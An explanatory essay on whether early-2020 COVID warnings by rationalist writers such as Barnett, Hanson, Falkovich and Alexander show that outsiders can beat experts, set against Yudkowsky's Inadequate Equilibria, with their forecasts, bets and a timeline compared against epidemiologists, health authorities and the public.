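# Early-2020 rationalist COVID warnings as evidence that outsiders can beat experts

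## What did Inadequate Equilibria argue, and why was COVID said to prove it right?

In January and February 2020, while most known cases of the new coronavirus were still in China, several writers in the rationalist community warned that it could become a disaster. The rationalists are a loose group centered on the forum LessWrong and blogs such as Slate Star Codex and Overcoming Bias, who share an interest in probability, cognitive bias and the risks of advanced AI. Few of them had any training in infectious disease. After the pandemic arrived, some rationalists and their admirers cited the warnings as proof that careful outsiders can beat experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had defended a version of that claim in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*.

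Six other writers come up repeatedly. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, writes Overcoming Bias. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote Slate Star Codex. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose "b-money" proposal preceded Bitcoin, bet that the stock market would fall. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional Magic: The Gathering player, later wrote long, regular updates on the pandemic. Jacob Falkovich writes the blog Putanumonit, and Matthew Barnett posted an early warning on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

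### The case for modesty

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, Yudkowsky (2017) asks when a person should expect to do something unusually well. One answer, which he calls modest epistemology, is that people should give their own reasoning little weight when experts, or most people, disagree with them. On this view, an amateur who thinks they have found a mistake that all the professionals missed is probably wrong.

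There is some evidence for this view. One advocate of modesty whom Yudkowsky quotes cites the original study of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who scored in the bottom half guessed that they had beaten about 60% of test-takers, while people in the top half guessed about 70%. Feeling competent is therefore only weak evidence of being competent. The software developer Hal Finney concluded that on most issues people should start from the majority view and leave it only for very good reasons.

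There is also a more formal argument for modesty. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesian reasoners (people who revise their probabilities exactly as the evidence requires) cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement if they started from the same prior beliefs. An honest reasoner's opinion is itself evidence. If Alice gives rain a 70% chance and Bob gives it 40%, each infers that the other has seen something relevant and revises. They keep announcing and revising their estimates until they agree. Tyler Cowen and Hanson later extended the result to weaker assumptions, so a persistent disagreement between people with the same priors means that somebody has made a mistake.

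The day after Yudkowsky's chapter went online, Gregory Lewis (2017), a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, argued for a very strong form of modesty in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at judging trees and have shared every consideration they know of. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only those two numbers would settle on 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right answer can't depend on which of the two a person happens to be. When one side knows much more, Lewis thinks the other should simply defer, as the owner of a sundial should defer to an atomic clock.

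Lewis also offers a toy model in which n people's guesses scatter around the truth with a typical error of σ. If their errors are independent, the average of the guesses has a typical error of σ/√n, which is about a third of σ for ten people and a tenth for a hundred. If each pair of people's errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ² however large n is. Averaging the guesses of a thousand experts who all trust the same faulty report is therefore little more accurate than asking one of them.

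A critic might try to justify disagreeing with experts by showing that they share a bias. Lewis replies that this isn't enough. The critic must also be free of the bias, and the experts' greater knowledge must not outweigh it. Lewis's position is stricter than most of the views Yudkowsky was attacking, and when Lewis posted the essay to LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one commenter worried that readers would confuse it with those views.

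### Inadequacy analysis

Yudkowsky's alternative starts from the efficient-market hypothesis, which says that asset prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market with public facts. In a traditional joke, an economist refuses to believe there is a $20 bill on the pavement because somebody would have picked it up already. That reasoning is silly on a quiet street, but it makes sense if the bill has supposedly been on the floor of Grand Central Station for several hours.

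Yudkowsky thinks modern civilization is best at estimating the short-term price of one widely traded stock relative to another. Firms pay physicists millions to find errors in those prices, and the results come back quickly. Anyone who finds an error can profit by trading on it, and the trade moves the price towards the right value. On these prices, Yudkowsky is as modest as anybody and trusts the market over any private hunch.

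Most of life lacks this machinery. The later chapters give three kinds of reason why mistakes persist: the people who decide may gain nothing from getting it right, the people who know may be unable to prove that they know, or a repair may need many parties to move at once. Inadequacy analysis means asking, before deciding whether to trust the members of a field, whether their incentives would lead them to find and fix an error. When Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that ordinary lightboxes didn't help, he put up 130 LED bulbs for about $600 instead of assuming that doctors must have tried it. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second. The test had one patient and no control group, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But it was cheap to run, and no one else had a strong incentive to run it.

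Yudkowsky points out that in Aumann's agreement theorem, ideal Bayesians end up agreeing even though each follows their own best estimate throughout. The theorem doesn't imply that a real person should move towards people whose reasoning they have grounds to distrust. He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. When one advocate of modesty answered "just no", Yudkowsky replied that anybody who may say that is already using private judgement about when to defer. Lewis defers to experts and not to the public, which weakens the objection, but somebody still has to pick the experts. The argument seems to show that some private judgement is unavoidable, but not that a lot of it is wise.

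Yudkowsky doesn't say that outsiders usually beat experts. He warns that people who go looking for inadequacy will find it everywhere, whether or not it is there. As an example of his own error, he recalls fearing that a girlfriend was having a stroke when she had a migraine, which the emergency room nurses had presumably recognised. He also thinks that picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution to a healthy field. He defers to markets only on relative prices over short periods, and he adds in a footnote that it is much less obvious whether stocks in general are sensibly priced compared with bonds. A bet against the whole stock market, like Wei Dai's, is therefore partly outside what he defers to markets on.

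### The Bank of Japan

The book's main example of an outsider knowing better than experts is Yudkowsky's own view of Japanese monetary policy. He wrote in a draft that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money. A friend objected that Japan's slump had other possible causes, such as an ageing population and heavy regulation, and asked how a non-economist could claim to know.

Yudkowsky's answer was incentives. Only the Bank of Japan controls the Japanese money supply, and its governors earn no bonus if the economy grows. Investors may see the bank's mistake, but share prices already reflect it, so they can't profit from it and their trades don't correct it. An error that cost trillions of dollars could therefore last for years even if people could see it. Yudkowsky worked out the right policy by reading economics bloggers, especially Scott Sumner, and judged that they had the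 better argument.

An apparent test came in 2013, when the Bank of Japan, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that real GDP (output adjusted for price changes) immediately grew by 2.3%, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP".

That trend did not exist. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took office. Inflation didn't settle at the Bank's 2% target either, and a brief jump in prices in April 2014 almost certainly came from a sales tax increase.

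Barnett did not conclude that printing money was a mistake, and he did not strongly disagree with Sumner's general view. One reader replied that, since inflation hardly rose, the Bank had never really carried out the policy Yudkowsky wanted, which would leave the prediction untested. Barnett thought this too generous, because if the old policy had been costing trillions, even a partial change should have had a visible effect. Either way, the book's account of how a central bank could go on making a mistake still stands, but the example is no longer evidence that an amateur had caught one and that events then proved him right. The correction was still circulating in December 2025, when a commenter linked to it under a fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's AI research organisation.

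Even a clean success in Japan would have been a single case, and Yudkowsky himself called it cherry-picked. A reader of the chapter illustrated the problem by imagining somebody proposing 50 policies, of which governments adopt ten and eight work. Those eight successes look less impressive if 30 of the other proposals were ideas any expert could have dismissed. This selection effect arises because people remember successes and do not count comparable failures. A better test would be a large public event in which outsiders contradicted the authorities in writing before anyone knew the answer.

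### How COVID became the proof

Barnett's account is the most direct link between the book and the pandemic. In late January 2020 he posted a warning that the outbreak might become a global disaster. Almost two years later, he credited two friends, Dony Christie and Louis Francini, with persuading him through reasoning he described as in the vein of *Inadequate Equilibria*. Until then he had stayed quiet because hardly anyone on respectable forums was predicting anything big. His friends convinced him that this silence had little to do with the evidence. In his words, "it was a case of people not having models at all," rather than of people studying the outbreak and finding it harmless.

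The same reasoning applies to the $20 bill, which is probably fake if thousands of people have examined it and left it alone, but may well be real if nobody has looked at it. Barnett concluded only that he shouldn't treat silence as reassurance, which is a smaller claim than the one that later became popular, that epidemiologists were wrong.

Falkovich (2020) made the argument about conformity as events unfolded, in *Seeing the Smoke*, published on 27 February. He compared the public to people who stay seated in a room filling with smoke because nobody else has stood up, and offered to be the one who stands. He also noted that Yudkowsky had asked on Twitter ten days earlier how markets ought to react to an obviously looming pandemic. The question was pointed because Yudkowsky had professed such deference to market prices, but he did not present it as evidence for the book.

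In *The Path to Reason* (October 2020), which appeared on LessWrong as *The Treacherous Path to Rationality*, Falkovich wrote that rationalists "basically got everything about COVID-19 right" months ahead of most officials, journalists and "supposed experts". He credited this to explicit reason, by which he meant gathering data, calculating exponential growth, reading research papers directly and taking a pandemic seriously while it was still only a possibility. He thought most people had relied on intuition or on what was respectable to say.

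That explanation differs from Yudkowsky's. Falkovich praises a way of thinking, whereas Yudkowsky's book would start with what the officials stood to gain or lose. Falkovich also limits the lesson more than his opening boast suggests, since he calls a pandemic a very unusual case and says explicit reason has no such built-in advantage in most other areas. His later *Monastery and Throne* comes closer to inadequacy analysis, describing the job of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as telling other institutions which policies they can adopt without taking the blame.

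Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, had trusted the authorities and regretted it. On 4 February he told a worried friend that ordinary flu was the much greater risk. By the end of March both of the friend's parents had COVID. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, an anguished post from 30 March, Aaronson (2020) wrote the reply he wished he had sent. It told the friend to ignore official pronouncements and listen to contrarians, among them Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bill Gates.

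A day later he narrowed the point. He had lost faith in health authorities such as the CDC, but had more faith in his own ability to recognise individuals with good judgement, including epidemiologists and virologists. In the comments he agreed that many medical experts had been "extremely right extremely early on" and complained that they had almost never had power. His position is much closer to what Yudkowsky had written about choosing between experts than to the claim that amateurs beat the experts.

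The story spread well beyond the blogs. Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister in 2020, credited rationalists with convincing him that the country's policy had to change. A commenter on Yarrow's *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, a post that calls the whole story a myth, observed that this shows whom Cummings was reading but not who said it first. Falkovich connected the story to AI, closing his October essay with a hint that readers frightened by COVID should hear what else rationalists had to tell them. Below the hint was a picture of paper clips, a stock symbol for an AI that destroys the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. One reader replied that rationalists had arguably been right about AI risk as well, because mainstream figures now discussed it seriously, though that is rather weak evidence that they were right.

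### What the claim has to show

The episode supports the claim that outsiders can beat experts only if the warnings came before those of epidemiologists, virologists and others who study infectious disease. Falkovich's comparison groups these experts with officials and journalists, and Aaronson's concession shows how much the distinction matters. A blogger who was ahead of the CDC's public advice may still have been behind the epidemiologists whose work the blogger was reading.

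The warnings also need to have been accurate. This is hard to check, because a warning that something *could* be a catastrophe fits almost any outcome. A stated probability is easier to check, although one event can't settle whether 2% or 20% was the right number. Advice needs to be judged separately, since stocking up on food may be sensible even when disaster is unlikely.

Finally, reasoning must explain the success better than luck does. A reader of Aaronson's post, David Karger, asked how many of the people usually considered unreliable had turned out to be wrong this time. Aaronson answered that contrarians who were wrong should get no credit, but those who were right still deserved a great deal. But a single correct alarm is weak evidence about the person who raised it. Suppose a careful reasoner had a 60% chance of sounding the alarm in February 2020 and a habitual alarmist had a 90%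 chance. An observer who heard the alarm and saw it come true should then be slightly more inclined to think the speaker is an alarmist. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to know how they responded to threats that came to nothing. Barnett's record helps his case, since he says this was the only time he had ever publicly asked people to take an impending doom very seriously, but it contains only one alarm.

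## What did rationalist writers say about COVID in early 2020, and when?

### Barnett's 2% and the bet below it

Barnett made the earliest dated forecast of any of the main writers. In *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak*, which used case counts up to 26 January 2020, he put the chance of a global disaster, defined as over 50 million deaths within a year, at more than 2%. He had spent several hours that day reading about the virus and expected to sound alarmist. He later named one person, Travis Fisher, who had predicted something big before him. Fisher used Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probability estimates.

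Barnett argued mostly from the characteristics of the virus. People seemed able to pass it on for up to 14 days before they had symptoms. Few people were immune, no treatment existed, and about 3% of known patients had died. Barnett could find no other recent outbreak that fitted this profile as well, so he doubted that people should take much comfort from how SARS, swine flu and Ebola had ended. He also quoted an estimate from Imperial College London that each case had infected 2.6 other people on average. An outbreak shrinks only when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so control measures would have to prevent more than about 62% of infections (1 − 1/2.6).

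Barnett then fitted an exponential curve to China's official counts: cases = 38.7 × e^(0.389(t + 11)), where t is the number of days since 26 January. On this curve, cases double every 1.8 days. The next day's count also fell roughly on it. Growth that fast can't last, since the curve would have passed the world's population in early March. But Barnett didn't extend the curve, and used it only to show that growth had been fast and regular.

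Almost two years later he reviewed his post. He wrote that the 2% figure was its only concrete prediction and that he had not specified it very well. The death toll had not reached fifty million, but that doesn't refute a forecast of "more than 2%", since he could have privately put the chance at 3% or at 60%.

Barnett found that he had overestimated the death rate. In January he couldn't tell which distorted the early figures more, the uncounted mild cases or the patients who had not died yet. The uncounted cases turned out to matter more, and the true rate was below 1%. This matters to the forecast because 50 million deaths require about 1.7 billion infections if the virus kills 3% of those it infects, but 5 billion if it kills 1%. He correctly expected vaccines in about a year, though health authorities later said they would take much longer.

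One of his readers disagreed and offered to bet $100 at even odds that confirmed deaths would stay below 10,000 in 2020. A friend took the bet on 30 January, and by early February the reader thought the friend would probably win.

Another commenter, Justin, was far gloomier than Barnett. He multiplied three guesses: a 1/3 chance of a worldwide pandemic, a 1/3 chance that a given person would then catch the virus, and a 1/30 chance that an infected person would die. That gave roughly one death for every 300 people. He then raised the second number to 1/2, because an epidemic in which each case infects two others stops growing once half the population is immune. He raised the third to 9%, because hospitals might run out of ventilators. The new result was one death for every 67 people, or about 116 million expected deaths in a world of 7.8 billion. If the pandemic came, the estimate was 350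 million.

A commenter named Sean thought this was at least ten times too high and offered 5:1 odds on it. Sean had been asking people on social media to tone down what he saw as alarmist claims, including some from Harvard epidemiologists. A third reader pointed out that the odds were less generous than they looked, because Justin himself gave a two-thirds chance of no pandemic and so would expect to lose most of the time even if his numbers were right. Sean then raised the odds to 10:1, staking £500 against Justin's £50. Justin would win if the virus had killed more than 11.6 million people by 28 January 2021.

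On the official figures, Sean won easily. Metaculus' *What will be the total number of confirmed COVID-19 deaths globally* (2020) resolved at 5.45 million for the end of 2021, eleven months after the bet ended. The two had agreed that they could wait up to two more years if the count was uncertain and within a factor of ten of the threshold, but unreported deaths would have had to more than double the official total to change the result.

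Sean was right about the size of Justin's estimate, but when he improved the odds, he wrote that a severe global pandemic was looking less likely to him, and that was a more important mistake. Justin lost the bet, but in January he had given a pandemic a one-in-three chance and argued that people should take it seriously. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether anyone should bet on deaths. A reader called Chi found it morbid, and Sean offered to delete his comments. Others persuaded him to leave them up, arguing that public bets hold people accountable for their predictions.

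### Wei Dai on why governments wait

Wei Dai warned more about governments than about the virus. In LessWrong's February *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020), Dai asked whether anyone else thought a future existential accident, meaning one that threatens humanity's survival, would look like this outbreak, with "policy always one step behind what's necessary to control it". Dai reasoned that every alarm before a real catastrophe will have been false, and cited SARS, MERS, Ebola and every recent flu pandemic as earlier alarms. A government that overreacts to a false alarm suffers great political and economic damage for no benefit, so, in Dai's view, governments wait for unmistakable evidence and act too late.

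Commenters in the thread pointed out that in 1976 the US began a mass vaccination programme against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived, and public health lost credibility. They added that critics had accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of responding too aggressively to the 2009 swine flu. One commenter thought caution might be a reasonable lesson to draw from such cases. If the public trusts a health agency less after each false alarm, the agency has to count that as a harm, even when the expected benefits justified the precaution.

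Dai also wrote that no government seemed to be doing anything that could look like overreaction, which is hard to reconcile with China having already locked down Wuhan. In later comments in the same thread, after the US had rescued its financial markets, Dai qualified the theory, saying that governments can learn to react fast to a kind of crisis they have been through before, as Asian countries had with SARS. In the original comment, Dai had counted SARS among the false alarms that teach governments to wait. Both effects could be real in different countries, but then the theory doesn't predict much until someone specifies which countries will learn which lesson.

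The comment gave no probability or death toll, so it can't be scored as a forecast. But Dai clearly took the danger seriously, judging by the bet against the stock market. On 24 March, Dai added that on 8 February they had collected ideas for preventing or limiting the pandemic and then sent them to several people who worked on pandemic preparedness.

Other people in the thread did estimate the death toll, and their estimates differed widely. One wrote that 60 to 160 million deaths within about a year now seemed "plausible". When another commenter challenged this, the first explained that they meant a 10% chance of more than 50 million deaths, and lowered it to 5% after more reading. The challenger, starting from ordinary flu, estimated that if 700 million people caught the virus and about 1% died, the toll would be near 10 million without any containment and probably under a million with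 it.

### Hanson's factor of a million

Hanson's *Consider Controlled Infection* (2020), published in mid-February, was the most detailed of the February warnings and made the most checkable claims. It proposed that authorities consider deliberately infecting some people, so that different groups would fall ill at different times and hospitals and essential services could cope.

The proposal depended on a claim about how fast deaths would grow. Known deaths stood at 1,384 and had recently doubled every six days. Hanson concluded that at this rate, deaths would grow in four months "by a factor of a million, which is basically the whole planet". Four months is about 20 doublings, which would multiply deaths by 1,048,576, to about 1.45 billion by mid-June 2020.

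The actual number in mid-June was a tiny fraction of that. By the end of 2021, the official toll recorded by Metaculus was still less than 1/250 of it. Reported deaths had doubled about 12 times in 22 months, whereas at Hanson's rate they would have doubled 20 times in four months.

Hanson would probably reply, fairly, that he never predicted 1.45 billion deaths. A virus that kills 3% of the people it infects would need 48 billion infections to kill that many, so growth had to slow well before then. His arithmetic was meant to show that the virus could reach everyone long before a vaccine did. He estimated that a vaccine would take at least 18 months, more than four times as long as his four months, so he wrote that there was probably no time for one "unless long-term growth rates slow by more than a factor of four". He was wrong to treat that as unlikely, since growth rates slowed by a factor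 of about nine, on average, between his post and the end of 2021.

Hanson explicitly assumed that "we can't slow down infection very much", although he thought people could easily speed it up. He knew that China was keeping people home from work, but thought this could not last much longer. Evidence against him appeared within about two weeks. On 2 March, Alexander quoted a reader who had followed the Chinese figures and found that new diagnoses had fallen from between 3,000 and 4,000 a day in the first week of February to 415. Hanson's vaccine estimate was also too pessimistic, since by Barnett's account vaccination was widespread around January 2021.

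These two errors undermine the proposal. Infecting nurses and power-station workers early, in small batches, might save lives if the virus is going to reach everybody within months. But if distancing can slow the spread, it also keeps patients from arriving all at once, and some of the people who avoid the virus in the first year get a vaccine before they are exposed. Hanson did not want to start such a plan yet, though. He thought it might work with paid volunteers alone, and warned that a badly designed version could make things worse.

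Other parts of the post hold up well. Hanson thought containment had probably already failed, because people without symptoms seemed to be spreading the virus and because known cases outside China, then a few hundred, had doubled every week for four weeks. He expected intensive care to run short if too many people fell ill at once, and saw that this shortage alone could raise the death rate. His post clearly explained, in mid-February, why the timing of infections would matter as well as their number.

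Hanson also made bets that month, which are a better guide to what he believed than the factor of a million. *My 11 Bets at 10-1 Odds On 10M Covid deaths by 2022* describes how he bet, at ten to one, that the WHO would estimate at least 10 million deaths by 2022. A bet at those odds is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The official count at the end of 2021 was 5.4 million deaths, which would have lost Hanson every bet. *The Economist* estimated excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) at 18.6 million, with a 95% interval from 11.6 to 21.6 million. For many of the bets, the parties had agreed to take the geometric mean if there were two estimates. The square root of 5.4 × 18.6 is 10.02, so Hanson claimed victory by 20,000 deaths. Seven people paid him a total of $2,800. Two others, with $10,200 at stake, replied that he owed them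 money, and a third, who owed $5,000 by Hanson's reckoning, had not responded.

Hanson's reading seems reasonable, since the WHO says that reported deaths understate the toll and prefers excess deaths as a measure. Still, his forecast is modest evidence of foresight, because it was right under one definition of a COVID death and wrong under another. His willingness to risk money publicly in February counts for more, since most of the people he bet against must have thought such a toll very unlikely.

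### Alexander and Mowshowitz in March

Alexander didn't think he had seen the pandemic coming, though he is sometimes remembered as one of the people who did. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, written in April 2020, he recalled that he "started prepping half-heartedly in mid-February" and in early March advised his readers to prepare. He had never mocked anyone for being alarmist. He gave himself "a solid B-" overall. He explained that he hadn't announced in February that the pandemic was coming because it had been hard to predict, and that the people who did well were mostly better at acting on uncertain odds.

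His March advice is in *Coronavirus* (2020), a long collection of links and speculation from 2 March. He marked his confidence in it as "very weak" and asked readers not to let it overrule government agencies or their own common sense. He referred them to Falkovich for the reasons to prepare and suggested storing food so that they could avoid crowded supermarkets in a bad outbreak and stay home if they fell ill. He doubted that anyone needed to store water or buy a generator, because Wuhan still had water and electricity.

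Alexander also worked out whether a household in the San Francisco Bay Area should isolate itself at once. His analysis was sensible and easy to update, but far from an alarm. The area had ten reported cases. He guessed the true number might be about 30, 100 or 1,000, and that cases might double every 7, 3.5 or 2 days. In the worst case, there would be 10,000 new infections over the next week among 8 million people, and a household of five would have about a 1 in 160 chance of catching the virus. With the middle guesses, the chance was 1 in 15,000. He advised readers to check again the following week.

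He was torn about masks. He thought officials were oversimplifying when they told the public that masks did not work, and he had worn a respirator on the subway. But he wrote that any mask comfortable enough to talk through was probably too weak to help, and he told readers not to use masks or respirators unless they knew what they were doing. A few weeks later he reviewed the research and decided that masks probably did reduce the spread.

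Mowshowitz came later still. The first post in his collected COVID series, a fairly simple piece that cites Falkovich's, also dates from 2 March. The second, from the evening of 13 March, is about what schools do for children besides teaching them. By then the US had declared a national emergency and many states were closing their schools. On 17 March he criticised New York for locking down too slowly, and regretted not selling all his shares and betting that the market would fall. One reason he gave for not doing so was that "I didn't expect it to be this bad".

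Mowshowitz's series contains no warning from February. One admirer recalled, without being sure, that he had left New York before most people did, but that wasn't a public warning. His reputation on COVID rests on his later updates, which many readers relied on. Those updates may have been excellent, but they aren't evidence that he foresaw the pandemic.

### Falkovich and the fear of looking weird

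Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* appeared on his blog on 27 February and on LessWrong the next day. He took the image of the smoke-filled room from a 1960s psychology experiment. People who were alone when the room began to fill with smoke usually left quickly. When two other people in the room seemed unconcerned, almost everyone stayed, some for 20 minutes, while the smoke grew thick enough to hide things.

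Falkovich argued that human intuition is bad at exponential growth and very good at not looking weird in front of other people. He illustrated the first point with a standard puzzle in which a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. Many people guess that it covers half the lake on day 24, but it does so on day 47. On day 44 it covers only a sixteenth. Cases outside China were doubling about every five days, so a low case count was no reason to relax.

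He thought the fear of looking weird outweighed the usual incentives, so journalists would rather miss the story of the decade than publish something alarmist, and traders would rather miss a fortune than look weird. He therefore gave his readers permission to prepare and openly staked his reputation on that advice. He had no special information or expertise in viruses. He just cared a bit less than other people about looking foolish, and he credited the rationalists with teaching him that.

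Falkovich asked for modest precautions. A month's dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100. He had stocked up on necessities, put off booking flights for an April trip and, on 17 February, sold 10% of his shares. Such modest precautions make sense even if a bad outbreak is fairly unlikely, and he gave no probability, case count or death toll that anyone could later check. He came closest when he claimed that the new disease was 20 times as deadly as flu, based on WHO figures of 2% and 0.1%. One reader objected that on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where the number of infections was unusually clear, 6 of 706 infected people had died, or 0.85%. Someone replied that this was still more than eight times the rate for flu.

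Many rationalists were less worried than Falkovich. A commenter on LessWrong agreed that nearly everyone would be exposed to the virus within a year or two, but expected most of the harm to come from society's panic, as it had after 9/11. Another thought Falkovich's post should have encouraged people to react less. A moderator who featured the post said its main message was that people could worry if they thought worry was appropriate. A later reviewer judged that the post was roughly in step with that week's *New York Times* and worked best as a message to other rationalists.

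Falkovich's argument about conformity also raises a problem for his own explanation. A reader of his blog pointed out that the mathematics and research were no harder than schoolwork, and suggested that rationalists had found it easier to dissent because they had company. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people often went along with a group's wrong answer, but did so much less often if even one other person disagreed. On this account, the community helped its members dissent by surrounding them with people who were already worried, and it would have done so just as well if the worry had been mistaken. A reader in Australia described a similar experience. They had paid little attention to the virus because investors weren't worried, then read Falkovich's post the day it came out and began filling the pantry.

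## Were they ahead of epidemiologists, health authorities, forecasters and the public?

Whether the rationalists were early depends on which of them is compared with whom. Falkovich urged his readers to prepare on 27 February, two days after the CDC had given Americans much the same advice. Barnett's warning came a month before the CDC's.

| Date in 2020 | Experts, authorities, forecasters and the public | Rationalist writers |
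|---|---|---|
| 24–26 January | Imperial College estimates 2.6 new infections per case; 37% of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US | Barnett puts the chance of a global disaster above 2% |
| 30–31 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, and the US a national one | |
| 2 February | Many leading experts tell the *New York Times* that a pandemic is likely | |
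| 14 February | | Hanson proposes controlled infection |
| 20 February | Superforecasters see a 3% chance of over 200,000 cases in a month | |
| 25–26 February | The CDC tells Americans to prepare; Canada's health minister advises stockpiling | |
| 27 February | | Falkovich tells readers to prepare |
| 2 March | Shoppers are already emptying shelves in several North American cities | Alexander suggests storing food; Mowshowitz publishes his first COVID post |
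| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | |

### Domain experts

Barnett quoted an infection estimate that Imperial College had published only a day earlier, on 25 January. So even the earliest of these warnings relied on work by epidemiologists. Barnett added a probability that a specific catastrophe would happen.

A week later, on 2 February, the *New York Times* reported that many of the world's leading infectious disease experts thought a pandemic was now likely. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, told the paper that containment looked increasingly unlikely. The article appeared 12 days before Hanson's post and more than three weeks before Falkovich's. But it defined a pandemic as an ongoing epidemic on two or more continents, which could be mild, and the experts it quoted disagreed about how deadly this one would be. It shows that experts expected the virus to spread around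 the world, but not that they expected millions of deaths.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, tried to compare experts and contrarians directly. He was responding to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had cited Aaronson's post and argued that, until mid-March, people were better off trusting anonymous alarmists on Twitter than public health officials. Barak read what Hanson, Douthat and one of Imperial's research institutes had tweeted between 1 January and 14 February. The institute tweeted about the outbreak in the first 19 days of January, but Barak found nothing on it from the other two in that period. In late January Hanson praised China's response. In February he correctly predicted that the virus would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in his tweets through 13 February that readers couldn't have learned from the experts. On 14 February Hanson proposed controlled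 infection, and Douthat had not yet tweeted about the virus.

Barak had meant to cover more people and continue into March, but admitted that he got lazy. One institute and one economist are a very small sample, and Barnett would have been a stronger choice of contrarian. Publishing estimates is also different from telling people to prepare. Still, Barak's comparison makes it hard to believe that the experts were unaware of the danger. He also found that some had described it before the virus appeared. In 2019 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said he worried most about a new respiratory virus that could spread before people were ill enough to stay in bed. A Johns Hopkins report from the same year listed coronaviruses among the viruses that can cause mild infections and so spread unnoticed.

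Experts who understood the danger could still underestimate how fast it was growing. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed about 19 infectious disease modellers each week from 18 February. The modellers predicted how many confirmed cases the US would have by the end of the week, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their probabilities into a single forecast. In the first four surveys, the forecast's median was on average 51% too low, but its 90% interval contained the true number every time.

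By mid-March these experts were alarmed. The US had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, but their combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 by the end of the year. The reported total was about 337,000. That week, Mowshowitz wrote that he hadn't expected things to get this bad.

### Health authorities and the public

The CDC warned against travel to China two days after Barnett's post, and the WHO declared an emergency two days after that. On 31 January the US announced travel restrictions and a quarantine for some returning travellers. Americans could tell from these measures that the virus was serious, but not that their own lives were about to change. The CDC gave them that warning on 25 February, when it said that disruption might be severe and asked people to "prepare with the expectation that this could be bad".

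Barnett and Hanson were clearly ahead of that advice, but other rationalists were waiting for it. On the same day, San Francisco declared a state of emergency and LessWrong users discussed when the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to the forum, should cancel a Bay Area workshop. The top answer cited the CDC and suggested cancelling once the virus was spreading in the US and measures such as school closures were starting.

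Health authorities were slow in other ways. California didn't order people to stay at home until about a week after the national emergency of 13 March. But officials have to consider whether warning the public will cause panic, and bloggers mostly don't. One commenter on the EA Forum therefore argued that beating the government is evidence of competence, but not of being especially early.

Many ordinary people were worried too. Some North American shops sold out of face masks in January. In a Morning Consult poll on 24–26 January, 37% of Americans said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the US. A day or two later, Ipsos found that 49% of Canadians saw it as a threat to the world, but only 16% saw it as a threat to themselves and their families.

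Of the groups compared here, the general public is the one the rationalists were most plausibly ahead of. Nobody polled LessWrong's users in January, though, so nobody knows whether more than 37% of them were very concerned. It is also easy to tell a pollster that one is worried, and surprisingly many Americans said they were worried about Ebola and Zika, though fewer than for the new virus. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who lived in Massachusetts and read LessWrong, recalled being certain that life was about to change weeks before his friends and colleagues were, and said some of them thought he was being weird. He may be remembering this in his own favor, but Lewis, one of the community's sharpest critics on COVID, also said he was "pretty sure" that rationalists and effective altruists had an edge over the general population.

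### Forecasters and journalists

The superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, did badly on at least one important question. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* reports that on 20 February they gave only a 3% chance of there being more than 200,000 cases a month later. There were more than 200,000 by then. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters will see about one in 33 of their 3% events happen, but someone who had said 30% would have given the true outcome ten times as much probability and would deserve credit for it.

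None of the main rationalist writers is known to have given a number for that question. Hanson's bets come closest, because ten million deaths would require far more than 200,000 cases, but the bets allowed almost two years instead of a month. So the superforecasters' mistake shows that a respected group of forecasters misjudged how fast the outbreak would spread, but not that the rationalists would have done better.

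Alexander thought they probably wouldn't have. He thought the people who did well had estimated about the same probability as epidemiologists but acted on it more sensibly. He gave no figures for either group, so this is a guess. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he had met through LessWrong, is a good example. On 6 February she wrote in Vox that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but might, and that officials and reporters shouldn't tell people not to worry. She then wrote an article urging people to buy food and supplies. If her first article was a forecast, it was wrong, but her advice was good.

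Much of the press did far worse. Alexander notes, for example, that Vox asked in a tweet whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No", the *Washington Post* ran an article warning against an aggressive government response, and the *Daily Beast* complained that flu was the real threat. The *New York Times* ran a piece called "The pandemic panic".

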